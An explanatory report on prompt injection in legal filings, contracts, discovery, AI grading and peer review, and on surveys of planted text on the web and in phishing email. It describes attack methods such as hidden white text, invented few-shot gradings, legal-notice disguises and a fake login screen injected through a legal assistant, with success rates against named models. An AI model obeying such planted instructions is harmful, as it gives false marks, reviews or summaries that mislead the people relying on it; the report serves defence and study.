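In a criminal case, Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden instruction in a defence filing. Bernardes (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto para influenciar IA do STF*, reports that the court's security system found the instruction in the filing's header. It was a short phrase directing an AI to refuse commands given to GPT, and it contained no request for a favourable decision. The court's technical staff classed it as a possible attempt to bypass security or override a model's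 instructions.

According to Estado de Minas, the lawyer said he had not known about the phrase, but Moraes rejected this. Such a claim could be true, since a downloaded template or someone else's draft can carry a hidden command into a lawyer's own filing, as the same article warns. CIJMG (2026), guidance for judges in the state of Minas Gerais, describes prompt injection as inherently deliberate and a form of procedural fraud. That description fits someone who writes the hidden instruction, but a judge still needs evidence that the person who signed the filing knew it was there.

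Estado de Minas reports three more cases, in an article that also promotes a company's detection tool. Two were in the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters. In a criminal appeal, one panel found an instruction to interpret the filing in the defence's favour and referred the matter to the bar and to prosecutors. On the same day, another panel fined a municipality because its attorney had signed an appeal that contained a hidden command. In São Paulo, a labour court fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction to draft a judgment in their favour.

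The table compares the penalties.

| Court | Who received the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas labour court, May 2026 | Two lawyers | 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250; later a 30-day suspension by the bar |
| Court in Sousa, Paraíba, June 2026 | A lawyer | R$32,800 |
| Connecticut Superior Court, August 2026 | The self-represented plaintiff | Loss of electronic filing |
| Superior Court of Justice, September 2026 | A municipality | 10% of the claim's value |
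| Supreme Federal Court, September 2026 | A lawyer | Two minimum wages, R$3,242 |
| Supreme Federal Court, soon afterwards | A lawyer | R$5,000 |
| São Paulo labour court | Two lawyers | Ten minimum wages, about R$16,200 |

A fine based on the value of the claim can be many times larger than one based on the minimum wage, even for similar conduct. The courts also disagree about who should pay. The worker in Parauapebas did not have to pay a fine for the text his lawyers hid, but the municipality had to pay one for the text its attorney hid.

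None of these reports describes hidden text changing a judgment, but a successful attempt would be much less likely to be discovered than a failed one. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, has asked them to prepare for more attempts. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), issued on 9 June, proposes measures to prevent, detect, audit and respond to hidden commands in the AI systems that courts build or buy. The Superior Court of Justice now requires its staff to record each attempt in the case file.

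### Duties when writing and when reading

A lawyer can breach professional duties by planting hidden text, and perhaps also by failing to notice it. Bush and Gray, partners at a US law firm, list the rules an American lawyer would probably break by planting it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what lawyers certify when they sign a filing. Most states base their professional codes on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which require candour to the court (Rule 3.3) and fairness to the opponent (Rule 3.4), and forbid conduct that harms the administration of justice (Rule 8.4(d)).

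These rules cover more than filings. A lawyer who plants text in a letter to steer the other firm's AI tool could breach the duty of fairness even if no judge sees the letter. People who represent themselves aren't bound by lawyers' professional rules, but Elliott's case shows that a court can still use its authority over its own proceedings.

Bush and Gray also argue that a lawyer who relies on a manipulated summary may fall short of the duties of competence and supervision in Rules 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3. They give no example of a lawyer disciplined for this. It would be harsh to punish a lawyer for missing text designed to be invisible, but the case for discipline is stronger if the lawyer relied on the summary for an important decision and never opened the document.

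In Brazil, planting hidden text might be a crime. Sagin explains that some legal scholars would treat it as procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years in detention, but that this is contested. Procedural fraud means artificially changing the state of a place, thing or person to mislead a judge or an expert, and a sentence meant only for the other side's software doesn't fit that definition well.

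Hiding text in a patent application could bring a harsher penalty than a fine. The US patent office charges most applicants extra if they don't file the main text as a Word file, and its examiners use an AI tool to search for similar inventions. Bush and Gray argue that an applicant who hid text to steer that tool could end up with an unenforceable patent. A challenger would need clear and convincing evidence that the applicant intended to deceive the office and that it would otherwise have refused the patent. US law also lets outsiders submit documents about earlier inventions, so a competitor might plant text in someone else's application file. Bush and Gray describe these as risks and report no such case.

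### The law firm's own tools

The main readers at risk are probably opposing solicitors rather than judges. The London solicitor Benjamin Smith argues in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (2026) that the solicitor on the other side is the person most likely to run a party's document through AI software. That solicitor may use AI to summarise letters, build a chronology from witness statements or look for gaps in an expert report. Judges can impose a penalty if they find planted text, but if the solicitor misses it, the client may get bad advice.

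The security company PromptArmor showed that text planted in a document could make Vincent AI, vLex's legal research assistant, include web-page code in its answer. The lawyer's browser then ran the code and displayed a fake login screen inside the real Vincent AI site. A lawyer who entered a password there would have given it to the attacker, who might then have been able to read other clients' files.

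The design fault was letting an answer based on an untrusted document act as part of the web page. A tool can prevent this by removing code from its answers or showing it as plain text. ChatGPT had a related weakness in how it displayed links from summarised pages, but an attacker can use a false login screen to ask for the password directly.

Legal language can disguise an instruction. In 2025, the security company Pangea published a technique called LegalPwn, which placed commands inside text that looked like copyright notices, confidentiality notices and terms of use. Researchers asked models whether computer code was safe, and the planted text led some of them to approve harmful code. The test did not involve lawsuits or contracts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were among the models affected, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence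 of how current ones behave. The disguise could still suit attacks on legal tools, because people skip standard clauses and a tool can't reject a legal document for containing them.

Thomson Reuters says hidden text would not reach CoCounsel, its AI tool for lawyers. According to the company's *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, CoCounsel converts Word and PDF files with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads words from an image of the page. This should exclude white letters on a white background, but the claim is the vendor's own, and OCR does not remove instructions that people can see.

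A tool described as using OCR may not have this protection. Bush and Gray warn that OCR can still read hidden text. Sagin agrees with Thomson Reuters that OCR of a page image misses invisible text, but adds that modern tools usually take the text directly from the file when it is available. The suppliers Smith spoke to treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference material, but accept that no system can certify a document as completely free of planted instructions.

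### Contract wording that influences a review without hiding

The "contractual steganography" proposal concerns contract wording that is visible and legally valid but biases an automated review. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Here, the "message" would be the wording's effect on a model.

Suppose a software supplier sends a customer a contract that limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees. The customer's AI tool compares each clause with a list of terms the customer normally accepts and rates its risk as low, medium or high. The contract describes the limit as a balanced allocation of risk, because the supplier has found that this wording makes such tools more likely to rate it low. The tool does so, and the customer's lawyer reads only the clauses rated medium or high, so the customer signs the contract with the limit in place. A search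 for hidden text would not catch this, because the wording is visible.

Lawyers have long drafted contracts to favour their clients, for example by giving harsh terms reassuring headings or putting unwelcome ones deep in a long document. Ordinary drafting works through what the words mean to a reader, who can notice the advantage and object. Contractual steganography would instead rely on a model reacting to wording in a way that a careful lawyer would not, so a phrase that would also persuade an experienced lawyer that a term was fair is ordinary advocacy.

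The experiments by Wang and colleagues on text attached to offers and by Zhang and colleagues on task tampering make the idea plausible, but they support it only indirectly because neither used contracts. A tool that checks clauses against a fixed list may also be harder to steer than one that recommends a product.

A direct test would compare pairs of clauses that experienced lawyers consider equal in legal effect and risk. Researchers would run each version through the same review tool many times, since a model can rate the same text differently from one run to the next. If one version consistently received a lower risk rating, the difference would be due to its wording rather than its legal meaning.

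Such wording would also be hard to punish. Spader objected to Elliott's text because it was concealed, whereas both sides can read a visible clause. The wording might not even count as prompt injection if it only describes the clause in flattering terms and doesn't tell a reviewing system to mark it as low risk. Zhang and colleagues' test of authority would give much the same result, because a supplier may argue that its terms are fair but has no authority to set the customer's risk rating. The customer's best protection is to have a lawyer read the most important clauses, such as liability and termination, whatever rating the tool gives them.

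### One planted file among thousands

In many lawsuits, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A large case can involve hundreds of thousands of emails, and lawyers increasingly use AI to decide which ones are relevant. Smith asks whether an employee could hide an email from such a review by writing in it that the email should not match any search. The other side might then never receive it.

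This case is hypothetical, and Smith thinks the danger is easy to overstate. People wrote most of the documents in a review before anyone expected a dispute, so they had no reason to write instructions for a lawyer's software. The risk is greater for material written once a lawsuit is likely. Lawyers could check more recent documents more closely, or search the collection for text that gives instructions to an AI.

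How much one planted file can affect the results for others depends on how the tool processes them. If the tool judges each email in a separate context, an instruction in one email can affect only the judgment of that email. If it puts fifty emails in one context to write a chronology, an instruction in one could change how the model treats the other forty-nine. An error can also spread if the tool bases each summary on the previous one.

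Ordinary quality checks might miss a single email that was deliberately hidden from the lawyers. Lawyers often read a random sample of the documents that software has marked irrelevant, which can reveal that the tool makes many mistakes. But suppose the tool has marked 80,000 emails irrelevant, including one it should have kept. If the lawyers read 1,600 of them, they have only a 2% chance of seeing that one.

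A similar risk could arise in due diligence, when a buyer's lawyers examine a company's contracts and records before a purchase. The seller usually chooses the files and uploads them to an online data room. Smith's reassurance about old documents applies less well here, because the seller may write new indexes and summaries for the sale. By hiding text in one of these, the seller could make the buyer's AI tool overlook a lawsuit or a contract that ends when the company changes hands. But the hidden text would stay in the buyer's files as evidence of deception, and the seller could face a fraud claim after the sale.

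This seller is also invented. Spader warned in the ruling that text could in future be planted in an opponent's disclosed documents, a witness statement or an expert report. Elliott had planted text only in his own filings.

Smith points out that a solicitor might also unknowingly pass on a client's file that contains planted text. The recipient then needs evidence of what the file contained and who wrote it. Sagin advises lawyers to keep the original file without converting it and to ask the court for an expert examination. Converting the file to plain text would preserve the instruction but remove the white colour and tiny type that show someone tried to hide it.

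## Can a student or an author change an AI-assigned grade or review?

A student or an author can sometimes raise an AI-assigned mark by planting text in the work, although simple attempts mostly fail on the largest recent models. An opposing lawyer and a judge could each notice planted text in a court filing, but an essay may have only one human reader, and a teacher with 200 essays to mark may look closely at very few of them.

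Typically, a teacher gives a model the student's text and a rubric, which lists the marking criteria and the marks for each. Some teachers add a sample answer. The model returns a mark and a short justification. A learning platform can automate this process. In both cases, the rubric and the student's text are in the same context.

The controls that contained the leaks from Copilot and Agentforce do not help here, because a student who wants a better mark doesn't need to extract any data. Restricting the grader's permissions doesn't help either, because it must be able to report marks to the teacher, and it reports a false mark the same way.

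### The Wharton study

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested planted text in roughly 40,000 gradings. The gradings covered 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers. The rubric had five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, each worth up to two marks.

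The planted instruction to award full marks was either a single sentence or a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions. The researchers placed each version at the beginning, middle or end of a paper and had every model grade each variant ten times, along with a clean copy.

Planted text raised the average score across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by about 2.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed, and the changes in GPT-5.2's scores were too small to matter in practice. But the long paragraph raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the research papers by more than 10 points when it came at the beginning or in the middle, though not at the end. Planted text raised the scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison, by nearly 20 points on average.

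A teacher who uses one of the resistant models will usually get a fair mark, but probably no warning that the student tried to cheat. The three newer models' responses mentioned the planted text in only 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini's never did. The newer models' responses mentioned the single sentence in 2.3% of trials and the long paragraph in 0.6%. The paragraph also instructed the model not to mention it, which may explain some of the difference. Wanjura and colleagues advise schools to use a separate model to review high-stakes grading.

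### Studies that found graders vulnerable

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, got a much less reassuring result two months later. They used 30 questions on artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. They assumed the attacker is a student in an exam who hasn't seen the questions in advance and doesn't know the rubric or the grading model, so the student has to prepare one piece of text that works on any question.

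The researchers tried three kinds of planted text on five models. They wrote some by hand, as a student might. A second AI model generated others, revising the wording according to how the marks changed on practice questions. The third kind consisted only of 32 invented examples in which a grader had given full marks to answers regardless of quality; it contained no command. Averaged over all the tests, 56.9% of answers with planted text received a higher mark than the same answers without it.

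The invented examples worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer than 10% of marks in response to the handwritten or machine-refined commands, but was still vulnerable to the examples. Many grading systems give the model a few genuine marked answers to show the standard, so the invented ones resemble material the system is designed to learn from. A word limit would be a simple protection in short-answer tests, because 32 invented gradings are much longer than a normal answer. The machine-refined commands worked less well than the handwritten ones, probably because a mark alone doesn't show why an attempt failed.

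Li and colleagues also tested two defences. Adding a warning to the grader's instructions changed honest students' marks by less than 1%, but most models still raised the marks of more than 30% of answers with planted text. An injection classifier called PIGuard, which screens answers before grading, reduced that share to between 1 and 22% for the handwritten commands and between 15 and 23% for the invented examples. Those figures assume that the school can recover the mark a flagged answer deserved, which would require removing the planted text and grading the answer again. The published accuracy figures also imply that PIGuard wrongly flagged about four honest answers in every 1,000, so a school that treated each flag as proof of cheating would accuse some innocent students.

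An earlier study, *When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, *Education Sciences*, 2025), found every chatbot it tested vulnerable. The researchers gave 32 real answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University to the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot available to the public by August 2025. Marks ran from 0 to 12, with 4 needed to pass and 9 for a top grade. The hidden text was meant to obtain either a pass or a top grade.

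When the chatbots graded one answer at a time, every attempt reached its target. Planted text that asked for a pass raised marks by 1.4 to 2.3 on average, and text that asked for a top grade raised them by 3.8 to 5.6. When a chatbot graded the whole class in one session, requests for a top grade raised marks by only 0.4 to 2.0 on average and succeeded in 9 to 63% of attempts, depending on the chatbot. The planted text therefore had less effect in batch grading, although Milani and colleagues conclude that batch grading amplifies the bias. The chatbots also marked more generously in batches, and four of the six failed nobody even without planted text.

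A teacher can catch some of the false marks by reading the justification. DeepSeek gave one failing answer 9 out of 12 while describing the answer's analysis as "critically underdeveloped". Copilot's comments were consistent with its false mark. Without the planted text, it gave the same answer 3 marks, citing incomplete work and poor structure. With the planted text, it gave 9 and wrote that the answer addressed the key points. A teacher who checked only whether the comment matched the mark would have missed Copilot's error.

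*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes adding one sentence to the end of real exam essays, which a model then graded without protective instructions. The essays gained an average of 6.43 marks out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2, and one gained 16.

### Why the results differ

The table expresses average rises as a share of the full marking scale where the studies allow it.

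| Test | Graders | Planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanjura and colleagues | Three large models | A sentence or a paragraph | Marks rose by 2.6% of the scale |
| Wanjura and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | The same | Marks rose by nearly 20% of the scale |
| Li and colleagues | Five models, mostly small | Commands or invented examples | 56.9% of answers gained marks |
| Milani and colleagues, one at a time | Six chatbots from 2025 | A request for a pass or a top grade | Marks rose by 12 to 19% for a pass, 32 to 47% for a top grade |
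| Milani and colleagues, whole class | The same | A request for a top grade | Marks rose by 3 to 17% of the scale |
| School-leaving essays | A model with no protective instructions | One sentence | Marks rose by 24% of the scale |

Much of the disagreement comes from which models the studies tested. The Wharton group mainly tested the most capable models its vendors offered at the time. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6. The studies agree where they overlap most, since both found that a large Claude model resisted plain commands. Schools that grade thousands of answers have a reason to choose small models, which cost less to run.

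The attacks also differed in effort and type. Wanjura and colleagues did not tune their text to any model and warn that more sophisticated attacks might work better. Milani and colleagues adjusted their wording in preliminary trials until the chatbots followed it reliably. Li and colleagues used invented examples, a different kind of attack that the Wharton study did not try.

The studies also measured success differently. Li and colleagues counted any increase as a success, even if the planted text asked for full marks and the answer gained only one. If 57 answers in 100 each gained one mark out of 100, they would report a 57% success rate, while the Wharton method would show an average rise of about half a percentage point. In their own tests, GPT-5-mini with a warning in its instructions raised 54% of marks in response to the handwritten commands, but the average rise was 10.5% of the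 scale. The choice of measure can't explain the whole difference between the studies, because the smallest Llama model they tested raised marks by 55% of the scale under the same conditions.

### A borderline essay

Suppose a course marks essays out of 10, in whole marks, and requires 6 to pass. The Wharton average of 2.6 percentage points equals 0.26 of a mark, which would be the average gain if 26 essays in every 100 gained one mark and the rest gained nothing. A student whose work deserves 5 would then have about a one in four chance of passing.

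If 20 students in a class of 200 deserve a mark of 5 and all of them plant the text, about five who should have failed will pass. The class average will rise by less than 0.03 of a mark, so a teacher who compares it with last year's won't notice. The number who pass depends heavily on the grader. Claude Opus 4.5 would probably pass almost none of the 20, while a model that added a full mark on average would pass many.

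Many teachers re-mark essays that narrowly fail. That check would miss these five, because their false marks put them outside that group. Re-marking essays just above the pass mark as well would catch a rise of one mark, but not a jump from 3 to 9 like Copilot's. To catch a jump that large, a teacher would need to read a random sample from every grade.

### Hidden instructions in papers under review

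Researchers have the same incentive as students when they submit a paper for peer review, in which other experts advise a journal or conference whether to accept it. In mid-2025, Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers posted online before review. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the instructions asked for a positive review or told the reader not to mention weaknesses. The Decoder reports that most of the papers came from computer science departments, at 14 universities in eight countries.

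A professor at KAIST in South Korea called hiding prompts in papers unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper. Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI themselves, which would make the prompts a trap, or "honeypot", for reviewers who break the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) rejects this defence because the prompts consistently served the authors' own interests. Elliott's "audit" of the Connecticut court is open to the same objection, since it also served Elliott's own interests.

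The practice has since led to the retraction of at least one published article. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a tiny instruction inside a graph in a preprint, written in the graph's own colour. The instruction was to write a review that was balanced but favourable overall, which an editor might find more believable than unbroken praise. *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* had published the paper. The journal's publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it after the authors confirmed they had inserted the instruction, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

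According to that account, the instruction was in the published paper, but Brown told Retraction Watch that the journal version did not contain it. Readers of the journal therefore could not discover the attempt, and a journal that wants to catch such text has to search the submitted file. Brown found this instruction with an ordinary word search.

### What the hidden instructions achieve

Early tests gave mixed results on whether such instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test of an instruction like those found in the preprints. GPT-4o did not follow the request to leave out weaknesses. It also gave the papers very high ratings without the instruction, so the request for praise could not raise them much. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, used real review data and found that simple hidden text posed a high risk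 of manipulation.

A larger test suggests that the answer depends on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without a hidden instruction that looked like an ordinary notice to a human reader. They then looked at the papers each model had originally rated below 8 out of 10, the score they treated as acceptance.

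GPT-5.4 raised its rating for 9.5% of these papers and lifted 1.8% of them to 8 or above. Gemini 3 Flash lifted 63 to 69%, depending on the conference and year. GPT-4o-mini raised its rating for more than 90% of the eligible papers from two of the conferences but only 26% from the third, so a model's result on one set of papers is a poor guide to its result on another. The researchers tested no defences, and most of the models were small or inexpensive versions.

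Li, Xiong and colleagues also found that the instruction was most effective on Gemini 3 Flash at the end of the paper, but the Wharton group found that text at the end had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. A journal therefore can't protect itself by checking only the first or last page.

Authors can influence an AI review without hiding anything in the paper. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports an experiment that reworded papers' abstracts to get better AI reviews while leaving the science unchanged. The strongest version succeeded in about 38% of all cases and in more than half of the cases where the model had first recommended rejection. Ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

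This result supports the idea behind "contractual steganography", that visible wording can sway a model, although a flattering abstract isn't prompt injection. In Li, Xiong and colleagues' test, the hidden command never raised any of GPT-5.4 Mini's low ratings to 8, but in the other experiment, rewording an abstract raised the model's ratings by almost a point. The two experiments used different papers and measures, but they suggest that a model can resist a hidden command and still respond to style.

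### How conferences have responded

Conferences have made rules for both authors and reviewers. ICLR classified hidden instructions to AI models as research misconduct for its 2026 meeting. ICML, another major machine learning conference, divided its 2026 reviewers into two groups. One group agreed not to use language models, and the other could use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work.

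Hidden text in a paper can still reach a language model when reviewers are banned from using one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey conducted after the ICML reviews, with 1,486 responses. Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model. Among those with limited permission, 36.5% admitted at least one use that the rules forbade. People who broke the rules may have been more or less willing than others to answer, so the true shares could differ.

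Dudík also reports that ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random, and that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. This is reassuring about the use of AI in ordinary reviewing, but it doesn't measure how well reviewers would resist hidden instructions. The 22.5% also shows that some reviewers under the ban still used AI.

### Conferences that plant hidden text themselves

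*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML enforced its ban with the authors' own technique. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission for any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Software chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of selecting any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably include both phrases without realising it.

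The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, who had been required to review because they had submitted papers. A person checked every case. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

Ordinary AI detectors guess from a text's style whether AI wrote it, whereas a pair of random phrases is direct evidence that a model processed the planted instruction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method catches only careless users, because a reviewer can find the instruction or rewrite the output. Most models they tested included the phrases more than 80% of the time. This may differ from the Wharton results because adding a harmless phrase, unlike awarding full marks, does not corrupt the task, so a model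 may be less likely to refuse. If developers train models to ignore all planted instructions, this check will stop working.

NeurIPS used the same method for its December 2026 conference and met strong objections. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that converting papers into Word files had made some of the instructions visible (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted the text, and rejected the paper. He reversed this only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. Other reviewers may not have corrected the same mistake. The organisers told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but this did not help when reviewers never asked.

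The risk of a false accusation also depends on the phrases. The Transmitter quotes two from NeurIPS, including "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write, so it proves very little on its own. ICML's random pairs of phrases are much stronger evidence, if the phrases are unusual enough that people wouldn't use them by chance.

Auer also argues that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. But Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of AI-generated reviews. Neither account is a survey of the people affected. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* sharply criticizes ICML for policing a review process that already doesn't work, and predicts that people will soon remove the hidden text before using a chatbot. The penalty also affects people who did nothing wrong, because a rejected paper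 may have several authors, only one of whom wrote the offending review.

### Traps in school assignments

A teacher can set a similar trap by hiding an instruction in an essay question. For example, a question about the causes of the First World War might include an instruction in white text to mention a fictional treaty. A student who pastes the question into a chatbot may hand in an essay that discusses the treaty. The trap is free to set, and an invented treaty is better evidence of AI use than a detector's estimate that an essay "sounds like AI".

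A hidden line can also lead a teacher to accuse an innocent student. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud for blind people, uses the text in the file and may not indicate that some of it is invisible. A blind student could hear the line about the treaty as part of the question, search for the treaty in vain, and mention it because the teacher seems to have asked for it. A sighted student might see the line after copying the question into notes or opening it on a dark background. ICML's calculation of 0.0001 covers phrases that match by chance, not people who see or hear a hidden instruction and follow it in good faith.

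Disabled students are therefore more likely than other students to face the accusation, and they may lose marks because of the confusion even if nobody accuses them. A copy without the trap for students who use screen readers would solve this, but the teacher has to know who needs one, and students could find the trap by comparing the two copies. Even when the trap correctly detects AI use, it may not prove misconduct. If the school allows students to use AI for an outline, the treaty could pass from the outline into an essay that the student wrote alone. The fairest response is for the teacher to ask the student to explain the essay and where the treaty came from.

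### Learning platforms and AI tutors

No flaw of this kind appears to be publicly documented in a named learning platform or AI tutor, whereas Copilot has several numbered flaws. There is also no confirmed public case of planted text raising a student's official grade. The experiments used either systems the researchers had built or general chatbots that they gave real student work.

This is weak evidence that the platforms are safe. Milani and colleagues describe a teacher who downloads essays from a platform and uploads them to an ordinary chatbot, so the weakness would not appear in the platform's security records. A raised mark also leaves no broken link or strange email to investigate, the student won't report it, and the teacher may have no reason to check.

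An AI tutor could face a different risk if it reads material from other people. For example, one student could plant text in shared revision notes that makes the tutor teach classmates a wrong formula. If a grader is connected directly to the school's records, planted text might also make it change other students' marks. Limiting the grader's permissions would help. A platform can let the model propose a mark for one essay while ordinary software controls which record the mark may enter. It can also grade each essay in a separate context so that one student's text never reaches another's grading.

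## How often is this tried, and how often does it work?

In office, sales and legal tools, as in grading, researchers have demonstrated far more harm than anyone has confirmed in practice. Researchers' demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but the vendor has usually fixed the flaw before the public hears of it. Planted text in a real email or web page proves that somebody tried an attack, but the text may never have reached an AI tool, or may have failed when it did. The clearest case of harm to real victims, the theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant, may not have involved prompt injection.

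The hidden commands in court filings and research papers were real attempts, but people found them because they happened to look. To estimate how common such text is, researchers have to search a lot of material systematically, and this is easiest to do on the public web.

### Planted text on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team works mainly at research institutions and names no security vendor as an employer.

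The researchers compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and their software found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, judging similar ones as a group, and confirmed 12,075 instructions meant for AI systems. These appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 sites, or about one in every 124,000 pages and one in every 87,000 sites.

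The team then used Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, to find more examples, bringing the total to 15,387 on 2,042 sites. The extra examples help show what people plant, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the team searched those services only for planted phrases.

Relatively few people may be responsible for these examples. 54 wordings account for 95% of them. One wording appears on 1,018 sites, about half the total, and nearly the same number of sites use one unusual technical field to deliver an instruction. A single operator or shared server software could explain much of this repetition.

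Most of the text had aims other than stealing from office workers. Khodayari and colleagues classed 8,894 examples as attempts to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. They found 4,093 that tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 that tried to expose automated visitors. Only 1,521 tried to improve the reputation of a product, person or source, including 48 that promoted a job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or an AI system's standing instructions. Some examples had more than one aim, and the purpose of 2,632 was unclear.

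In the Common Crawl sample, website operators had planted about 81% of the examples themselves. Much of this text seems to come from a dispute between publishers and the companies that collect their pages for AI. About 87% of all the examples were invisible to visitors, often because the text was in a part of the page that browsers never display.

The researchers found that 99% of the examples told the model to abandon its task and do something else. This is partly because they searched largely for phrases that give such commands. A false statement about an authorised refund, like those in the task-tampering experiments, would probably not have matched any of them.

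The search would also have missed many instructions that were written in other languages, disguised, placed inside images or behind a login. A site could show planted text only to AI tools and send Common Crawl an ordinary page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum. The count also covers only websites, while office assistants mainly read private emails and files.

### Google's 32% increase

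Google's *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) reports on repeated searches of the same archive. Software looked for common phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results. Google found pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI tools away. A smaller, malicious category was meant to steal data or destroy files.

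Detections in that malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published the percentage without the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 examples to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Part of the increase might also reflect changes in which pages Common Crawl collected.

The total amount of planted text may have grown more slowly. Khodayari and colleagues identified 9,676 pages with planted text in October 2025. They then checked copies from three months earlier and found the text already on 8,600 of them, so the number of such pages could have grown by at most about an eighth in that time. This doesn't contradict Google's figure, because the comparison covers an earlier period and every kind of planted text.

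Google found little sign of skilled attackers. It saw no significant use of the data-stealing techniques that researchers published in 2025, and most of the malicious text looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI tools gain abilities and attackers automate their work. It sells AI products and uses the same post to assure readers that it is ready for them.

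The security company Forcepoint also searched for planted text. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thinks that identical wording on several sites points to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition and concluded only that planting such text is becoming routine. Identical wording could also appear because unconnected site owners copied the same phrase, for example from a blog post.

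Google's search excluded most social media, as Common Crawl does. It also used known phrases to select the passages that Gemini examined, so attacks in unfamiliar wording never reached Gemini.

### Phishing emails written for people and assistants

On 7 October 2026, the email security company Barracuda reported phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence. It had a password-protected attachment and included the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to malicious software or a stolen password.

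The email also contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still describe it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary. Researchers at Permiso had shown that an attacker could exploit users' trust in Copilot in a similar way, but this email came from criminals.

Barracuda gave other examples, including an invoice with hidden text meant to make an assistant add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did the task could end up sending money to the attacker.

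This campaign is more relevant to office assistants than the web searches are, because the planted text was in email. But Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's account does not show that any assistant obeyed the text or that anyone lost money. A security company can count only the emails it sees and recognises, so it would miss a well-disguised instruction, and its customers may not be typical. Barracuda also sells protection against such emails.

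Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described harmful prompts hidden in innocent-looking emails. Barracuda's two reports show that criminals have tried the method over more than a year, but they don't give counts, so they can't establish whether it has become more common.

OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda also found more than a million emails with hidden harmless text. The text was meant to make a security filter misjudge the email. It contained no instructions for an assistant, so these emails don't count as prompt injections.

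### Success rates in tests

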